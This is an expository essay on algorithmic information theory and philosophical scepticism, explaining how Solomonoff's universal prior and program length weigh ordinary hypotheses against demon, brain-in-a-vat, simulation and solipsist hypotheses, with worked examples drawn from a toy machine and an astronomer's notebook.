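# Simplicity priors and hypotheses of conspiracy or hidden deception

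## What a simplicity prior is and what counts as a hidden deception

A simplicity prior is a rule that gives a hypothesis a lower starting probability the longer its shortest description is. It puts Occam's razor, the advice to prefer the simpler of two explanations, into a form one can calculate with. The rule belongs to algorithmic information theory, the branch of mathematics that measures information by the length of computer programs. It interests philosophers because it bears on the old worry that some hidden agent or process produces what a person observes, and that the world those observations suggest does not exist.

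Suppose an astronomer records the position of Jupiter on every clear night for ten years. One explanation of the records is that a planet circles the Sun under gravity and reflects sunlight into the telescope. Another is that there is no planet, and a demon puts a speck of light each night exactly where such a planet would have appeared. Both explanations fit every record, so the records alone give no reason to prefer either. Almost nobody takes the demon seriously. The task is to say how much less probable the demon explanation is, and why.

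The planet is the ordinary hypothesis, on which the observations come from the world they seem to come from. The demon is a deception hypothesis, on which a hidden agent or process produces observations that suggest a different, false source. The observations must suggest a false source to count as a deception, so ignorance of a cause is not enough. Newton's contemporaries did not know what produced gravity, but that did not make the night sky misleading about the planets. A faulty telescope that gives scattered readings is not a deception either, because scattered readings suggest a fault rather than another world. A deception requires neither malice nor a mind. A vivid dream counts, because a process in the sleeper's brain produces the appearance of a room that is not there. A deception can also be small, as when a few officials forge a table of measurements and mislead its readers about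 one matter.

The demon comes from René Descartes, who in the *Meditations* of 1641 imagined a deceiver powerful enough to make the sky, the earth and his own body into illusions. He had already considered that he might be dreaming, in a passage that Lang's *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity* quotes for its conclusion that "there are never any sure signs" of being awake. Descartes resolved these doubts by offering a proof that God exists and does not deceive. Bertrand Russell gave an answer that does not depend on God in *The Problems of Philosophy* (1912). He granted that all of life could logically be a dream, but objected that this hypothesis is less simple than common sense. His example was a cat that appears in one part of a room and later in another. A real cat would have walked there, whereas a mere series of appearances would have stopped existing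 and started again somewhere else. But Russell offered no measure of simplicity, and without one we can't say how much less probable the demon is than a real earth.

### Hypotheses as programs

Ray Solomonoff proposed a measure of simplicity in a report of November 1960. A sequence of symbols gets probability 2^-n if its shortest possible binary description has n digits, a rule quoted in *Raymond J. Solomonoff 1926-2009* (Gács and Vitányi, 2011). A description here is a program that makes a general-purpose computer print the sequence. The measure is now named after the mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov, who independently reached the same notion of a shortest description a few years later. Solomonoff recalled in a 2003 lecture, *The Universal Distribution and Machine Learning*, that Kolmogorov had been looking for a definition of randomness.

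To apply the rule to the astronomer, we can write the notebook as one long string of 0s and 1s, x, since each position is a pair of numbers and each number has a binary form. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011) argue in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* that any problem of inductive inference reduces to predicting how such a string continues.

A hypothesis is then a program that prints x. The program for the planet contains the law of gravity, the masses and starting positions of the bodies, and a rule that converts a computed position into a notebook entry. A program can keep printing past the end of x, and the extra bits are its predictions.

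*The Application of Algorithmic Probability to Problems in Artificial Intelligence* (Solomonoff, 1986) describes a machine that could run the program. It has three tapes: a one-way input tape, a one-way output tape, and a work tape on which it can move back and forth. Because the machine cannot go back over its output, further input can lengthen what it has printed but never change it. Such a machine is called monotone. It suits a record of observations, which also grows without changes to its earlier entries.

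A universal machine can run programs written for every other monotone machine. *(Non-)Equivalence of Universal Priors* (Wood, Sunehag and Hutter, 2011) describes the usual construction. Each program for the universal machine starts with a header that identifies one particular machine, and the rest of the program is input for that machine. The header must mark its own end so that the universal machine can separate it from the input. There are many universal machines, and the length of each program depends on which one is chosen.

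The Kolmogorov complexity of x, written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs x on the chosen machine. Rathmanner and Hutter compare two thousand-digit numbers. The phrase "one thousand 9s in a row" describes the first completely. The second is random and has no complete description much shorter than itself. The phrase "a random thousand-digit number" doesn't identify it, because almost every number of that length fits the phrase. No procedure computes K(x) for every x. A program that outputs x shows that K(x) is at most that program's length, but Solomonoff remarks that however long one has looked for a further regularity, ten more minutes might reveal one.

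### The universal prior

Many programs print x besides the shortest, and the universal prior counts them all. Suppose that fair coin flips fill the input tape, one bit per flip. The chance that the tape opens with some particular program of n bits is 2^-n. Add up these chances over all the programs whose output begins with x, and the result is

$$M(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,U(p)=x*} 2^{-\ell(p)}$$

Here U is the universal machine, ℓ(p) is the length of p in bits, and the asterisk means that anything may follow x. The sum includes only minimal programs, which no longer print x if their last bit is removed. Otherwise each program would be counted again for every string of unused bits added to its end. M(x) is therefore the probability that U prints something starting with x when its input bits are chosen by coin flips.

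In Solomonoff's first version, the weights added up to infinity. There are 2^n strings of length n, so giving each one a weight of 2^-n makes the total for every length 1. In 1960 he added a factor that shrank as the strings got longer, a fix that Gács and Vitányi call ad hoc. His later journal article, *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I* (1964), came closer to a proper definition, but according to its abstract "few rigorous results are presented". By 1968 David Willis had worked out an exact version in a paper that Solomonoff refereed and recommended, but the other two reviewers turned it down.

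Around 1970, Leonid Levin, a student of Kolmogorov's, introduced the form of the prior used today. On a monotone machine, no minimal program for x is a prefix of another minimal program for x, so a sequence of coin flips can begin with at most one of them. Their probabilities therefore sum to at most 1. Some programs print x and then nothing more, so the probabilities that x continues with a 0 and with a 1 can sum to less than 1. Solomonoff accepted Levin's form but preferred to rescale these probabilities so that they sum to 1.

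The coin-flip picture gives short programs more probability without assuming anything about simplicity. Rathmanner and Hutter derive this from indifference. If every program of exactly 20 bits is equally likely, each has probability 2^-20. When a program uses only its first 5 bits, 2^15 of the 20-bit programs are that same program with different padding. Together they have probability 2^15 × 2^-20 = 2^-5, while a program that needs all 20 bits has probability 2^-20. Using a length other than 20 gives the same weights.

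Because the weights fall so fast, the length of the shortest program roughly determines the sum. According to Gács and Vitányi, minus log2 of M(x) is at most the length of the shortest program whose output begins with x, and it falls below that length by at most twice the length's logarithm. For a shortest program of 1,000 bits, the gap is at most about 20 bits. One can therefore usually compare hypotheses by comparing the shortest program for each.

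Nobody can evaluate M(x) by hand for a real universal machine, but a toy machine with two instructions shows how the sum works. If the first bit on its input tape is 0, the toy machine copies every later input bit to its output. If the first bit is 1, it reads one more bit and prints that bit forever.

Two minimal programs print the string 1111. The program 11 prints 1s without end and has weight 2^-2. The program 01111 copies out four 1s and has weight 2^-5. So M(1111) = 1/4 + 1/32 = 9/32. The only minimal program for 1101 is 01101, which copies it out, so M(1101) = 1/32.

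If coin flips had produced the strings directly, each would have had probability 1/16, and neither would have helped predict the next bit. Lang considers this contrast central to the theory, because a random history gives no basis for prediction, while a random program makes regular histories likely. Under the toy machine's prior, the probability that another 1 follows 1111 is M(11111)/M(1111) = (1/4 + 1/64)/(9/32) = 17/18, whereas after 1101 the next bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1.

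### Weighing one hypothesis against another

Evidence enters through Bayes' rule, P(H|x) = P(x|H)P(H)/P(x). The term P(x|H) is the likelihood, the probability that the hypothesis gives to the observations actually made. The denominator P(x) is the same whichever hypothesis one is assessing, so, as Hutter, Legg and Vitanyi (2007) note in *Algorithmic probability*, it drops out when the question is only how two hypotheses compare. For a deception D and an ordinary hypothesis O, that leaves the odds form of the rule:

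$$\frac{P(D\mid x)}{P(O\mid x)} = \frac{P(D)}{P(O)} \times \frac{P(x\mid D)}{P(x\mid O)}$$

The posterior odds are the prior odds times the ratio of the likelihoods. Suppose the toy machine has one source that prints only 1s (programs that open with 11) and another that tosses a coin for each bit (programs that open with 0). Their prior weights are 1/4 and 1/2, so the prior odds of the all-1s source to the coin source are 1 to 2. The record 1111 has probability 1 under the all-1s source and 1/16 under the coin source. The likelihood ratio is therefore 16, and the posterior odds are 8 to 1 in favour of the all-1s source.

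The coin in this comparison is a probabilistic hypothesis. It spreads its probability over many strings and does not commit itself to any of them. The universal prior has a second form, a weighted mixture of such hypotheses:

$$\xi(x) = \sum_{\nu} 2^{-K(\nu)}\,\nu(x)$$

The sum runs over every hypothesis ν whose probabilities a program can at least approach from below. K(ν) is the length of the shortest program that specifies ν, and ν(x) is the likelihood. Wood and colleagues get from the program form to a mixture by splitting each program into a header and a remainder. A header of length ℓ contributes a factor of 2^(−ℓ). The remainders' contributions add up to the probability that the machine named in the header prints x when coin flips supply its input, and that probability is a likelihood. On the toy machine, M(x) is half the coin's probability for x, plus a quarter if x is all 1s, plus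 a quarter if x is all 0s. For 1111 this gives 1/32 + 1/4, the same 9/32 as before.

M(x) and the mixture with weights 2^-K(ν) agree up to a constant factor that does not depend on x. Measured in bits, they therefore differ by at most a fixed amount, however long the record x is. Wood and colleagues prove a stronger result for mixtures whose weights can vary. Ignoring the empty string, every M is exactly equal to some mixture, and every mixture is exactly equal to the M of some universal machine.

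Logarithms turn all these products into sums. The total cost of a hypothesis H in bits is

$$\text{cost}(H) = \ell(H) - \log_2 P(x\mid H)$$

that is, its program length plus minus log2 of its likelihood. Every bit of difference in cost is a factor of two in the posterior odds. The all-1s source costs 2 + 0 bits and the coin costs 1 + 4, and the difference of 3 bits is the 8 to 1 above. The four bits that the program 01111 carried as text have turned into four bits of lost likelihood, so a hypothesis pays for its random bits whichever form one uses.

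A simplicity prior penalizes a hypothesis once for the length of its program, while the likelihood penalizes it at each observation according to how poorly it predicted the result. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, writes minus log likelihood as a running total of these losses. A hypothesis that gave the observed bit a probability of 1/2 loses 1 bit, and one that gave it 0.99 loses about 0.015 of a bit. Sterkenburg shows that, on any sequence, the running loss of the weighted mixture of hypotheses exceeds that of any hypothesis in it by at most minus log2 of that hypothesis's starting weight. So a complicated hypothesis that predicts well will eventually overtake a simple one that keeps predicting badly, and its complexity only delays this.

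A demon who copies Jupiter's orbit would produce exactly the observations that gravity predicts, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the posterior odds equal the prior odds. Suppose, for illustration, that the program describing the demon is 100 bits longer than the one describing the planet. The odds against the demon are then 2^100 to 1, or about 10^30 to 1, and they stay the same after ten years of observations.

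### Three meanings of "rule out"

Whether such odds rule the demon out depends on what "rule out" means. The phrase has three common meanings, and they give different answers in this case.

In the strictest sense, a hypothesis is ruled out when its probability is zero, which happens if it gives the actual record no chance of occurring. For example, a single 0 in the record rules out a source that prints only 1s. No later run of 1s can change this, because zero times any likelihood ratio is zero. A universal prior never rules out a program before seeing data, because every program has a finite length n, and 2^-n is always above zero. Hutter and colleagues connect this with Epicurus's advice to keep all hypotheses consistent with the data. A demon whose program prints the astronomer's record therefore has some positive probability, and keeps it for as long as the record and the program agree.

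"Ruled out" can also mean that a probability is too low to matter for a given purpose. An astronomer planning tomorrow's observations can ignore a hypothesis with odds of 10^30 to 1 against it, or even a million to 1, but somebody deciding whether to trust a document that looks forged may want to investigate a chance of one in a hundred. Bayes' rule gives the probability, but whoever has to act must choose the threshold. The prior alone can put a hypothesis below that threshold. The demon hypothesis takes 100 extra bits to describe, which makes it improbable enough to ignore for any ordinary purpose before anyone makes an observation.

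Or the probability may shrink as evidence comes in. After ten 1s in a row, the odds of the coin against the all-1s source are 1 to 512, and after a hundred they are about 1 to 6 × 10^29. They never reach zero, and early in the record they may still be too high to neglect. Odds shrink like this only if the two hypotheses give the observations different probabilities. A demon who might have put the light anywhere in the sky becomes less probable relative to the planet every night the light appears on Jupiter's orbit, but even ten years of entries don't change the prior odds of a demon who copies the orbit. Only the length of his program could rule him out, and only by making his probability too low to matter.

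## Writing the deception as a program that fits every observation

We assumed that the demon's program had 100 extra bits. To see where such a figure could come from, we have to write the deception as a program. The same story about a demon can be written as programs of very different lengths, depending on how the demon obtains what he shows.

### A program for any record

For any record, there is a deception that fits it. Take a record x of n bits. One program that outputs x is a copy instruction followed by x itself, like 01111 on the toy machine. Add a description of a deceiver who reads the entries off this list and shows them to the observer one at a time. The longer program still outputs x, and like every program it has some weight. Since this works for every x, no observation could strictly rule out every deception.

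A deception of this kind is scripted, because its program contains the whole record as a list. To estimate the program's length, suppose that the astronomer's notebook is 10,000 bits long and that an ordinary program of 500 bits outputs it exactly. Suppose also that 60 bits are enough to describe a deceiver and connect him to the observer. These figures are illustrative. Nobody has measured them on a real machine, and only how they combine matters here.

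A list of the entries with no deceiver takes about 10,030 bits. The entries take up 10,000, and the other 30 or so hold the copying instruction and the length of the list, so that the machine stops copying in the right place. The scripted deception adds its 60-bit deceiver, for a total of about 10,090 bits.

A less wasteful deceiver would calculate what a planet would do and show the observer the result. His program contains the 500-bit ordinary program and runs it. This is a parasitic deception, and its program is 500 + 60 = 560 bits long. It needs no list because the law of gravity generates the entries.

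| Program | Length for a record of 10,000 bits | Length for a record of 20,000 bits |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 500 | 500 |
| Parasitic deception | 560 | 560 |
| Bare list | about 10,030 | about 20,030 |
| Scripted deception | about 10,090 | about 20,090 |

If the ordinary program keeps predicting correctly, as the last column assumes, each new entry lengthens the script but not the parasitic program. At 10,000 bits, the parasitic deception is 9,530 bits shorter than the scripted one and 9,470 bits shorter than a list with no deceiver. The demon hypothesis is therefore easier to defend if the demon knows physics and uses it to generate the observations.

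The order is different for a very short record. If the overhead stays at 30 bits, a script for n bits of data is 90 + n bits long, which is shorter than the planet program's 500 bits when n is below 410. After a few nights at the telescope, program length therefore gives the astronomer no reason to prefer a planet to a script. It favours the hypothesis that the entries have no pattern over the hypothesis of a deceiver, because the bare list is always 60 bits shorter than the script. Once the record passes 470 bits, the planet program is shorter than the bare list, and the difference grows as the record gets longer.

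### Why the odds never move

Against the parasitic deception, as against any demon who copies Jupiter's orbit, a longer record gains the planet nothing. Before each observation the deception D runs the ordinary hypothesis O, so D gives every possible next entry exactly the probability that O gives it. Written out one observation at a time, the posterior odds are

$$\frac{P(D\mid x_1\dots x_n)}{P(O\mid x_1\dots x_n)} = \frac{2^{-560}}{2^{-500}} \times \prod_{t=1}^{n} \frac{P(x_t\mid x_1\dots x_{t-1}, D)}{P(x_t\mid x_1\dots x_{t-1}, O)} = 2^{-60}$$

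Every factor in the product is 1, so the odds against the deception are 2^60 to 1, or about 10^18 to 1, both before the first observation and after the ten-thousandth.

The result doesn't require O to predict with certainty. If O gives a reading a probability of 0.9 and the reading fails to appear, O and D both lose about 3.3 bits. A surprising observation doesn't help D either. Suppose Jupiter appears a full degree from where the 500-bit program puts it. That refutes both the program and the demon hypothesis that relied on it. But if the astronomer finds a better program of 520 bits, a demon who runs that program can be described in 580 bits. The parasitic deception is therefore disfavoured from the start, and no evidence refutes it without also refuting the ordinary hypothesis it copies.

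The planet and the parasitic demon may be a single hypothesis. In *Inductive Simplicity and the Matrix*, the philosopher Gilbert Harman and the engineer Sanjeev Kulkarni (2003) write that if we identify hypotheses with their predictions, a scientific hypothesis and its demonic counterpart are the same hypothesis. The mixture form of the universal prior merges the planet and the demon in this way, because they give every record the same probability and so share a single term at 500 bits. The program form keeps them separate, with the planet at 500 bits and the demon at 560.

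We can use either form for prediction, but to draw conclusions about what exists we need the program form. We also need to adopt the convention that a program's inner workings describe the world behind the observations, which the program form doesn't supply. The 2^60 therefore depends on a philosophical decision about how to read programs as well as on the mathematics.

Epistemologists call this underdetermination, and in *Dismissing Skeptical Possibilities* Vogel treats scepticism about the external world as a case of it. The usual example is now a brain in a vat that gets its sensory input from a computer. In *Is Cartesian Skepticism Too Cartesian?* (2019), Vogel uses biv(M) for the case where a state of affairs M is false and a computer gives the brain the input that M would have given it. The sceptic argues that experience supports M and biv(M) equally, and that nobody knows either of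 two contrary propositions when the evidence supports both equally, so nobody knows M.

In Bayesian terms, the claim about experience is that the likelihood ratio is 1. A person with a simplicity prior can accept that and still put the odds at 2^60 to 1 in favour of M. The arithmetic doesn't settle whether a belief that owes its high probability to the prior counts as knowledge. The case for scepticism also depends on the standard of assessment. In *Formal Epistemology and Cartesian Skepticism*, Tomoji Shogenji finds that scepticism gains support if we assess statements by their safety and informativeness, but that we can defeat it if we assess models by their complexity and their fit with the data.

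### Whether a deception must copy the world and then add to it

Briesen (2008) points out in *Skepticism, Externalism and Inference to the Best Explanation* that anyone who relies on complexity has to explain why the sceptical explanation is more complex and why a more complex explanation is less likely to be true. We can answer the second question with the universal prior, if we accept its picture of programs written by coin flips. We have not yet answered the first, since we have only stipulated the figure of 60 bits.

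Jonathan Vogel has argued since 1990 that the extra complexity is unavoidable. *Skepticism and Spatial Objects* (Hasan, 2018) sets out his argument. The sceptic replaces each thing in the ordinary world with a computer file. Where wind from a window moves a sheet of paper, a "wind" file activates a "paper motion" file, and both produce the same experiences as before. The pattern of causes is identical, so the computer hypothesis seems to explain as much as the ordinary one, and just as simply. Vogel replies that the computer hypothesis needs an extra rule. Two objects cannot be in one place at the same time because of what a place is, so the ordinary hypothesis needs no rule to forbid it. The computer hypothesis does, because two files could otherwise share whatever magnetic property stands in for place.

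One might answer that solid bodies keep each other out because of forces between their particles, and those forces could have been different. Vogel's better example is the triangle inequality, that any side of a triangle is shorter than the other two combined.

We can test the argument by asking how a program would store the triangle. Suppose its corners are at (0,0), (3,0) and (3,4). A program that stores these coordinates and computes the distances gets 3, 4 and 5, and the triangle inequality holds without any instruction to enforce it. A program that stored the distances as arbitrary labels could contain 3, 4 and 9, and would need an extra rule to exclude this. It would also be long, since a hundred points in space have 4,950 distances between them but only 300 coordinates. So Vogel's complaint is correct about a deceiver who replaces geometry with a table of facts, who has the same trouble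 as one with a script, but it doesn't apply to a deceiver who stores coordinates.

Hasan makes a similar objection using a demon who imagines a spatial world. A demon with a faultless grasp of geometry can't imagine a triangle that breaks the inequality, so whatever is necessary in real space is necessary in the imagined one. Kevin McCain had replied on Vogel's behalf that the demon must still choose a plan and stick to it, though he could have done otherwise. Hasan answers that the real world could also have been arranged differently, and it also keeps to the arrangement it has. This seems right, because the 500-bit program already specifies the arrangement and a parasitic demon uses the same specification. The demon's program is longer only by the part that routes the result through the demon to the observer.

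Laurence BonJour attributed the deception hypothesis's disadvantage to that part. On his account, which Hasan also discusses, a deceiver who works from a representation of the ordinary world succeeds only if that world would have produced these experiences and the deceiver's mechanism copies its effects correctly. The ordinary hypothesis needs only the first condition. But BonJour noted that if the deceiver is a god who cannot fail, the second condition is certain to hold, so adding it doesn't lower the hypothesis's probability. Counting program length avoids this problem because the program has to specify the god whether or not he could fail.

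Hasan's own argument is about how objects look from different angles. A coin usually looks like an ellipse, occasionally like a circle, and edge-on like a line. The ordinary hypothesis explains all of these views with one disc, one path of movement and one law of projection. The computer hypothesis could link each view to the disc's file separately, but it would then need many unconnected rules where the ordinary hypothesis needs one. If the computer instead applied the law of projection itself, the computer hypothesis would be as simple as the ordinary one, because both would use the same calculation.

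This supports a qualified version of Vogel's conclusion. If a deception doesn't copy the structure of the ordinary world, its program has to use lists instead, and a long record of observations makes those lists very long. If it does copy that structure, its program contains the ordinary program and something more. The argument doesn't exclude a deceiver who produces the same observations by some other, shorter calculation.

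### The wrapper

Harman and Kulkarni call a hypothesis "parasitic" if it uses the ordinary explanation "enclosed in a wrapper". To predict anything with the brain-in-a-vat hypothesis, one first works out what the ordinary hypothesis predicts and then adds that things will be as if it were true.

The claim that the observations are as if there were a planet follows from both the planet hypothesis and the demon hypothesis. A claim that follows from two rival hypotheses can't be less probable than either, however long it takes to state. The wrapper lowers the probability only if it includes the claim that a deceiver exists and the planet doesn't, which is why Vogel builds the falsity of M into biv(M).

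Harman and Kulkarni base their preference for the unwrapped hypothesis on statistical learning theory, which studies how well different policies for choosing rules predict new cases. In this theory, VC dimension measures how rich a class of rules is. Roughly speaking, the richer the class, the harder it is to find data that no rule in it fits. Curves of the form a sin(bx) + c have only three adjustable numbers, but a curve with rapid enough waves can nearly always pass through every data point, so the class has infinite VC dimension. In certain cases, preferring rules from less rich classes leads to fewer errors on new data.

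A scientific hypothesis and its demonic counterpart will make the same errors, so this result gives no direct reason to choose between them. Harman and Kulkarni extend it by analogy with a straight line, which can be written as a quadratic whose first coefficient is zero. The function is the same, but the quadratic form belongs to a richer class, which they see as a reason to count the linear form as simpler. They suggest that the demon hypothesis may belong to the class of all hypotheses of the form "the data will be as if φ were true", where φ can be any scientific hypothesis. That class has infinite VC dimension.

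But the planet hypothesis belongs to an equally rich class, that of all scientific hypotheses φ. One could also put the demon in a narrow class by considering only demons who imitate Newtonian planets. The preference therefore depends on the class chosen for each hypothesis, and Harman and Kulkarni say only that the demon's class is "perhaps" the richer. Counting program bits avoids this choice, because the wrapper has a length of its own. But the count depends in a similar way on the choice of notation, since, as Harman and Kulkarni also mention, any rule can be written as a single symbol in a suitable notation. On a universal machine with a one-bit instruction for "a demon shows the output of what follows", the wrapper would add almost nothing to the program's length.

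### Adding up many deceptions

Even if each deception is improbable, the probability that some deception is true can be high. Bradley (2021) addresses this problem in *Objective Bayesianism and the Abductivist Response to Scepticism*. He grants that simpler hypotheses deserve higher priors and asks how much this weakens the sceptic's case.

Bradley takes an argument about layers of deception from the philosopher Michael Huemer. At level 1, nobody builds a realistic simulation. At level 2 somebody does, at level 3 the people in that simulation build one of their own, and there is no highest level. Since the probabilities of infinitely many levels must add up to 1, they have to fall eventually, and any peak in the middle would be arbitrary. So level 1 should be the most probable, but it may be only slightly more probable than level 2. If each level had nine-tenths of the probability of the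 level before, level 1 would have a probability of one in ten, and some form of simulation would be likely.

Huemer's other argument is about how many versions of a hypothesis there are. Suppose the one-universe and two-universe hypotheses each have a probability of 1/2. In a single universe, Newton's laws either hold or fail, so each version gets 1/4. With two universes there are four combinations, so each gets 1/8. Every particular deception is then less probable than every particular version of the ordinary world, but the deceptions together still have a probability of 1/2, the same as the ordinary versions together. Bradley concludes that the gains from both of Huemer's arguments are modest and that scepticism remains a serious alternative.

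This is far from 10^18 to 1, almost entirely because probability falls at a different rate. Bradley's principles require a decline but don't fix its speed, whereas the universal prior halves the weight with every added bit. If each layer of deception adds 60 bits, the layers have 2^-60, 2^-120, 2^-180 and so on of the ordinary hypothesis's weight, and their total is barely more than the first layer alone. The question about Newton's laws in the second universe adds one more bit, which gives the same halving that Bradley finds. Under the universal prior, specifying the second universe also takes bits, so the two families no longer start with equal weight.

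Bradley's worry still applies in a weaker form, because there are many possible deceivers. A million of them, each with a gap of 60 bits, would together reduce the gap to about 40 bits. A deceiver who might show the observer anything needs separate treatment because, as Michael Huemer argues, a story that could explain any other experiences about equally well explains ours poorly.

### Spelling out the demon, and a rival that needs none

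The word "demon" is short in English, which can make the hypothesis look simpler than it is. Chen (2020), in *Time's Arrow and Self-Locating Probability*, asks what laws describe the demon's actions and whether there is a physical model of how he deceives anyone. Ordinary laws of physics and initial conditions describe the real world. The demon, vat and dream hypotheses need extra details, and Chen says these hypotheses are much more complex once those details are spelled out. A demon with beliefs, plans and a motive would presumably need a far longer program than a relay that passes numbers on, for which sixty bits might suffice.

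But the main point of Chen's paper is that complexity is not a reason to reject every sceptical hypothesis, and the exception involves no deceiver. Physicists explain why ice melts and people age by supposing that the universe began in a state of very low entropy, or roughly, a highly ordered state. On a rival theory, the universe spends nearly all its time in disorder, and its present arrangement is a random fluctuation. Childhood photographs and memories of last year would then have formed by chance, and most of what they seem to record would never have happened. This hypothesis still involves deception, because the records suggest a false past.

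Without further assumptions, the fluctuation theory does badly, because the most common fluctuations that contain an observer produce a lone brain with no world around it. Chen adds the postulate that we are in one of the fluctuations that look exactly like a state the standard theory allows. The two theories then give the present evidence the same probability. Chen also judges them about equally simple, and concludes that each should get a probability of roughly one half if they are the only candidates. Chen chooses fluctuations with 500 years of normal history, enough to include all of modern physics, in response to the objection that the theory undermines its own support by implying that the experiments behind it probably never took place.

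The two theories may not be equally simple. The added postulate picks out its fluctuations by reference to the standard theory, so a program for it would have to contain that theory's starting condition, to specify which states count, as well as something about fluctuations. Chen acknowledges this dependence but thinks any penalty for it would not be decisive. Yet if simplicity is measured in bits, a difference of only ten bits would make the odds 1,024 to 1. The standard theory also needs a postulate of its own, that we live in the first stretch of cosmic history, before everything reaches equilibrium. Nobody has written either program, and the difference could be a few bits in either direction, so simplicity is a much weaker defence here than it is against a demon.

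Chen's later *Laws of Physics* (2023) gives simplicity a more definite role. It proposes that, other things being equal, simpler propositions are more likely to be laws, and uses this principle to choose between theories that fit the same evidence. The principle is limited to laws because the broader claim that simpler propositions are more likely to be true leads to a contradiction. The "as if" claim shows how this can happen, since a longer statement that follows from a shorter one must be at least as probable.

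### Leaving out the external world

Solipsism is the view that nothing exists except one's own stream of experience. It dispenses with Jupiter, the Sun, the telescope and other people, so it may seem the simplest hypothesis. Russell's example of a cat that moves and grows hungry while unobserved is a weak objection, because a cat in a dream can also turn up in a different corner, or hungrier than before, although no cat existed in between. The solipsist can say that appearances follow one another in this way by a law of experience.

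Harman and Kulkarni list several meanings of "simpler", including having fewer entities and being shorter to state. Solipsism is far simpler by the first measure, but the number of objects hardly affects length. If one rule places all the stars, a program that computes a billion of them needs only about 27 bits more than a program that computes ten, because only the count changes.

The solipsist still has to produce the 10,000 bits in the notebook. Listing them takes 10,030 bits. A law of experience could be shorter only by capturing the regularities in the entries, and these are intricate. Jupiter drifts eastward against the stars, slows down, moves backwards for about four months, and then goes forward again. The obvious way to get the positions exactly right is to use the ordinary program, which computes the orbits of Jupiter and the Earth and the direction from one to the other.

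Suppose the solipsist accepts this, runs the ordinary program, and adds only that the bodies in it are not real. The program is still 500 bits long because it contains no deceiver and so needs no wrapper. Program length therefore gives no reason to prefer the astronomer's reading to the solipsist's. The factor of 2^60 applies only to hypotheses that add something to the computation. Answering this solipsist requires the convention that whatever the program computes is part of the world it describes, and a solipsist will see no reason to adopt that convention.

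There might also be a shorter, undiscovered law of experience. A full realist account has to describe the light's path from the planet into the eye and the brain's response to it, which may take a great many bits. A law that described the experiences directly could omit all of this. If someone found one that fitted the notebook in 450 bits, the universal prior would favour it over the planet by 2^50 to 1. No procedure computes K(x), so we can't in general prove that no such law exists. We can only point out that every successful attempt to shorten the record so far has relied on a description of planets.

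### A simulation that deceives nobody

In *The Matrix as Metaphysics*, David Chalmers (2003) denies that a perfect simulation would deceive the people in it. He argues that if you have always been in a computer simulation of an entire physical world, then three things are true: physical processes consist of computations, beings outside our space and time created those processes, and your mind is also outside our space and time but interacts with them. None of this implies that there are no tables. Quantum mechanics changed what physicists think tables are made of, but people still correctly believed that they were sitting at them. Chalmers thinks the same would be true if everything turned out to consist of bits. He doesn't argue that the simulation hypothesis is improbable, and says that he cannot rule it out.

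If he is right, some of the programs above are in the wrong category. A parasitic program contains the ordinary program, so it computes the motion of all the same bodies. If a computed planet is a planet, the astronomer is right that Jupiter exists and mistaken only about what it is ultimately made of. The program is still 60 bits longer and the odds are still 2^60 to 1, but they are now odds against an unusual theory of what matter is made of. The scripted program computes no planet, so its victim really would be deceived, but it takes 10,090 bits, which makes its prior probability negligible.

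The obvious objection to Chalmers's view is that a simulation of a thing is not the thing. Chalmers considers this objection, and readers who find it convincing need not change their assessment of the parasitic demon. But even if Chalmers is right, his argument doesn't cover a case that Briesen discusses, because he assumes that the person has always been in the simulation. Suppose that you lived an ordinary life on Earth until five minutes ago, when somebody put your brain in a vat and destroyed the planet. Your word "tiger" got its meaning from real tigers, so when you now say that there is a tiger in front of you, you mean an animal, and you are wrong because there isn't one.

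The program for a recent vat is only slightly longer than the one for a lifelong vat. It runs the ordinary world up to some entry in the notebook and introduces the deceiver from there on. Specifying one entry among 10,000 takes about 14 bits, so the program is 574 bits long and the odds against it are 2^74 to 1. If we add up the programs for all 10,000 possible starting points, their total weight is roughly that of the 560-bit program. The sceptic can therefore propose a recent deception that makes people's present beliefs false, at odds of about 2^60 to 1 against.

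## Charging the deception for its random bits

A sceptic facing odds of 2^60 to 1 against can try to shorten the program. The parasitic demon's program contains the planet's program, and the scripted demon's contains the whole notebook. The sceptic can drop both by specifying only that a deceiver shows the observer something and leaving the details to a random tape, a supply of fair coin flips that the program can read.

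The program for this unspecific deception is just the 60-bit deceiver connected to the tape, which makes it 440 bits shorter than the planet's program. Before the astronomer has written anything down, this deceiver is therefore 2^440 times as probable as the planet under the universal prior.

### Why every matched bit costs a bit

The advantage disappears as the notebook fills up. Suppose the deceiver reads one bit from the tape, shows it to the observer, and then reads the next. If the notebook begins with a 1, the first tape bit has to be a 1, which happens half the time. If the notebook continues with a 0, the second tape bit has to be a 0, and only a quarter of all tapes begin with 10. Every further bit in the notebook halves the fraction of tapes that still agree with it. For a notebook x of n bits, the joint probability is

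$$P(\text{deceiver and } x) = 2^{-60} \times \underbrace{\tfrac12 \times \tfrac12 \times \dots \times \tfrac12}_{n \text{ times}} = 2^{-(60+n)}$$

With 10,000 bits in the notebook, the unspecific deception needs 10,060 bits and the planet needs 500. The odds against the deception are therefore 2^9,560 to 1, a number with 2,878 digits. The sceptic went wrong by comparing the 60 bits that produce some record or other with the 500 bits that produce this one.

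The scripted deception took 10,090 bits, so moving the notebook from the program to the tape saves only the 30 bits of copying overhead. The entries take 10,000 bits in either place.

A more ingenious deceiver might scramble the tape, or use it to choose among a stock of pictures. However he uses it, the likelihood of a record is the fraction of tapes that lead to it, and these fractions can't add up to more than 1. There are 2^10,000 possible records of 10,000 bits, so their average likelihood is at most 2^-10,000. The deceiver can make the astronomer's record more probable than that only by making other records less probable, and then his program needs instructions about which records to favour.

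Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Occam's Razor* shows what would happen if the penalty for storing a random bit in a hypothesis were smaller than the gain from predicting that bit correctly. Suppose a coin lands heads, tails, tails, heads, heads, tails. The hypothesis that somebody fixed the coin to land in exactly that order fits the result 64 times better than the hypothesis that the coin is fair. Storing the order takes six bits, and the penalty for those bits has to cancel the factor of 64. Otherwise we would eventually conclude that every fair coin is fixed.

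### The deceiver does no work

The unspecific deceiver is more probable than the planet as long as 60 + n is less than 500, which is until the notebook reaches 440 bits. Even with a shorter notebook, an astronomer has little reason to believe in him, because a program that simply copies the tape to the output, with no deceiver in it, might take only 10 bits. That program gives every record the same likelihood as the deceiver does and is 50 bits shorter, so the odds favour pure noise over the deceiver by about 10^15 to 1, however long the notebook gets. The noise program is also more probable than the planet until the notebook reaches 490 bits.

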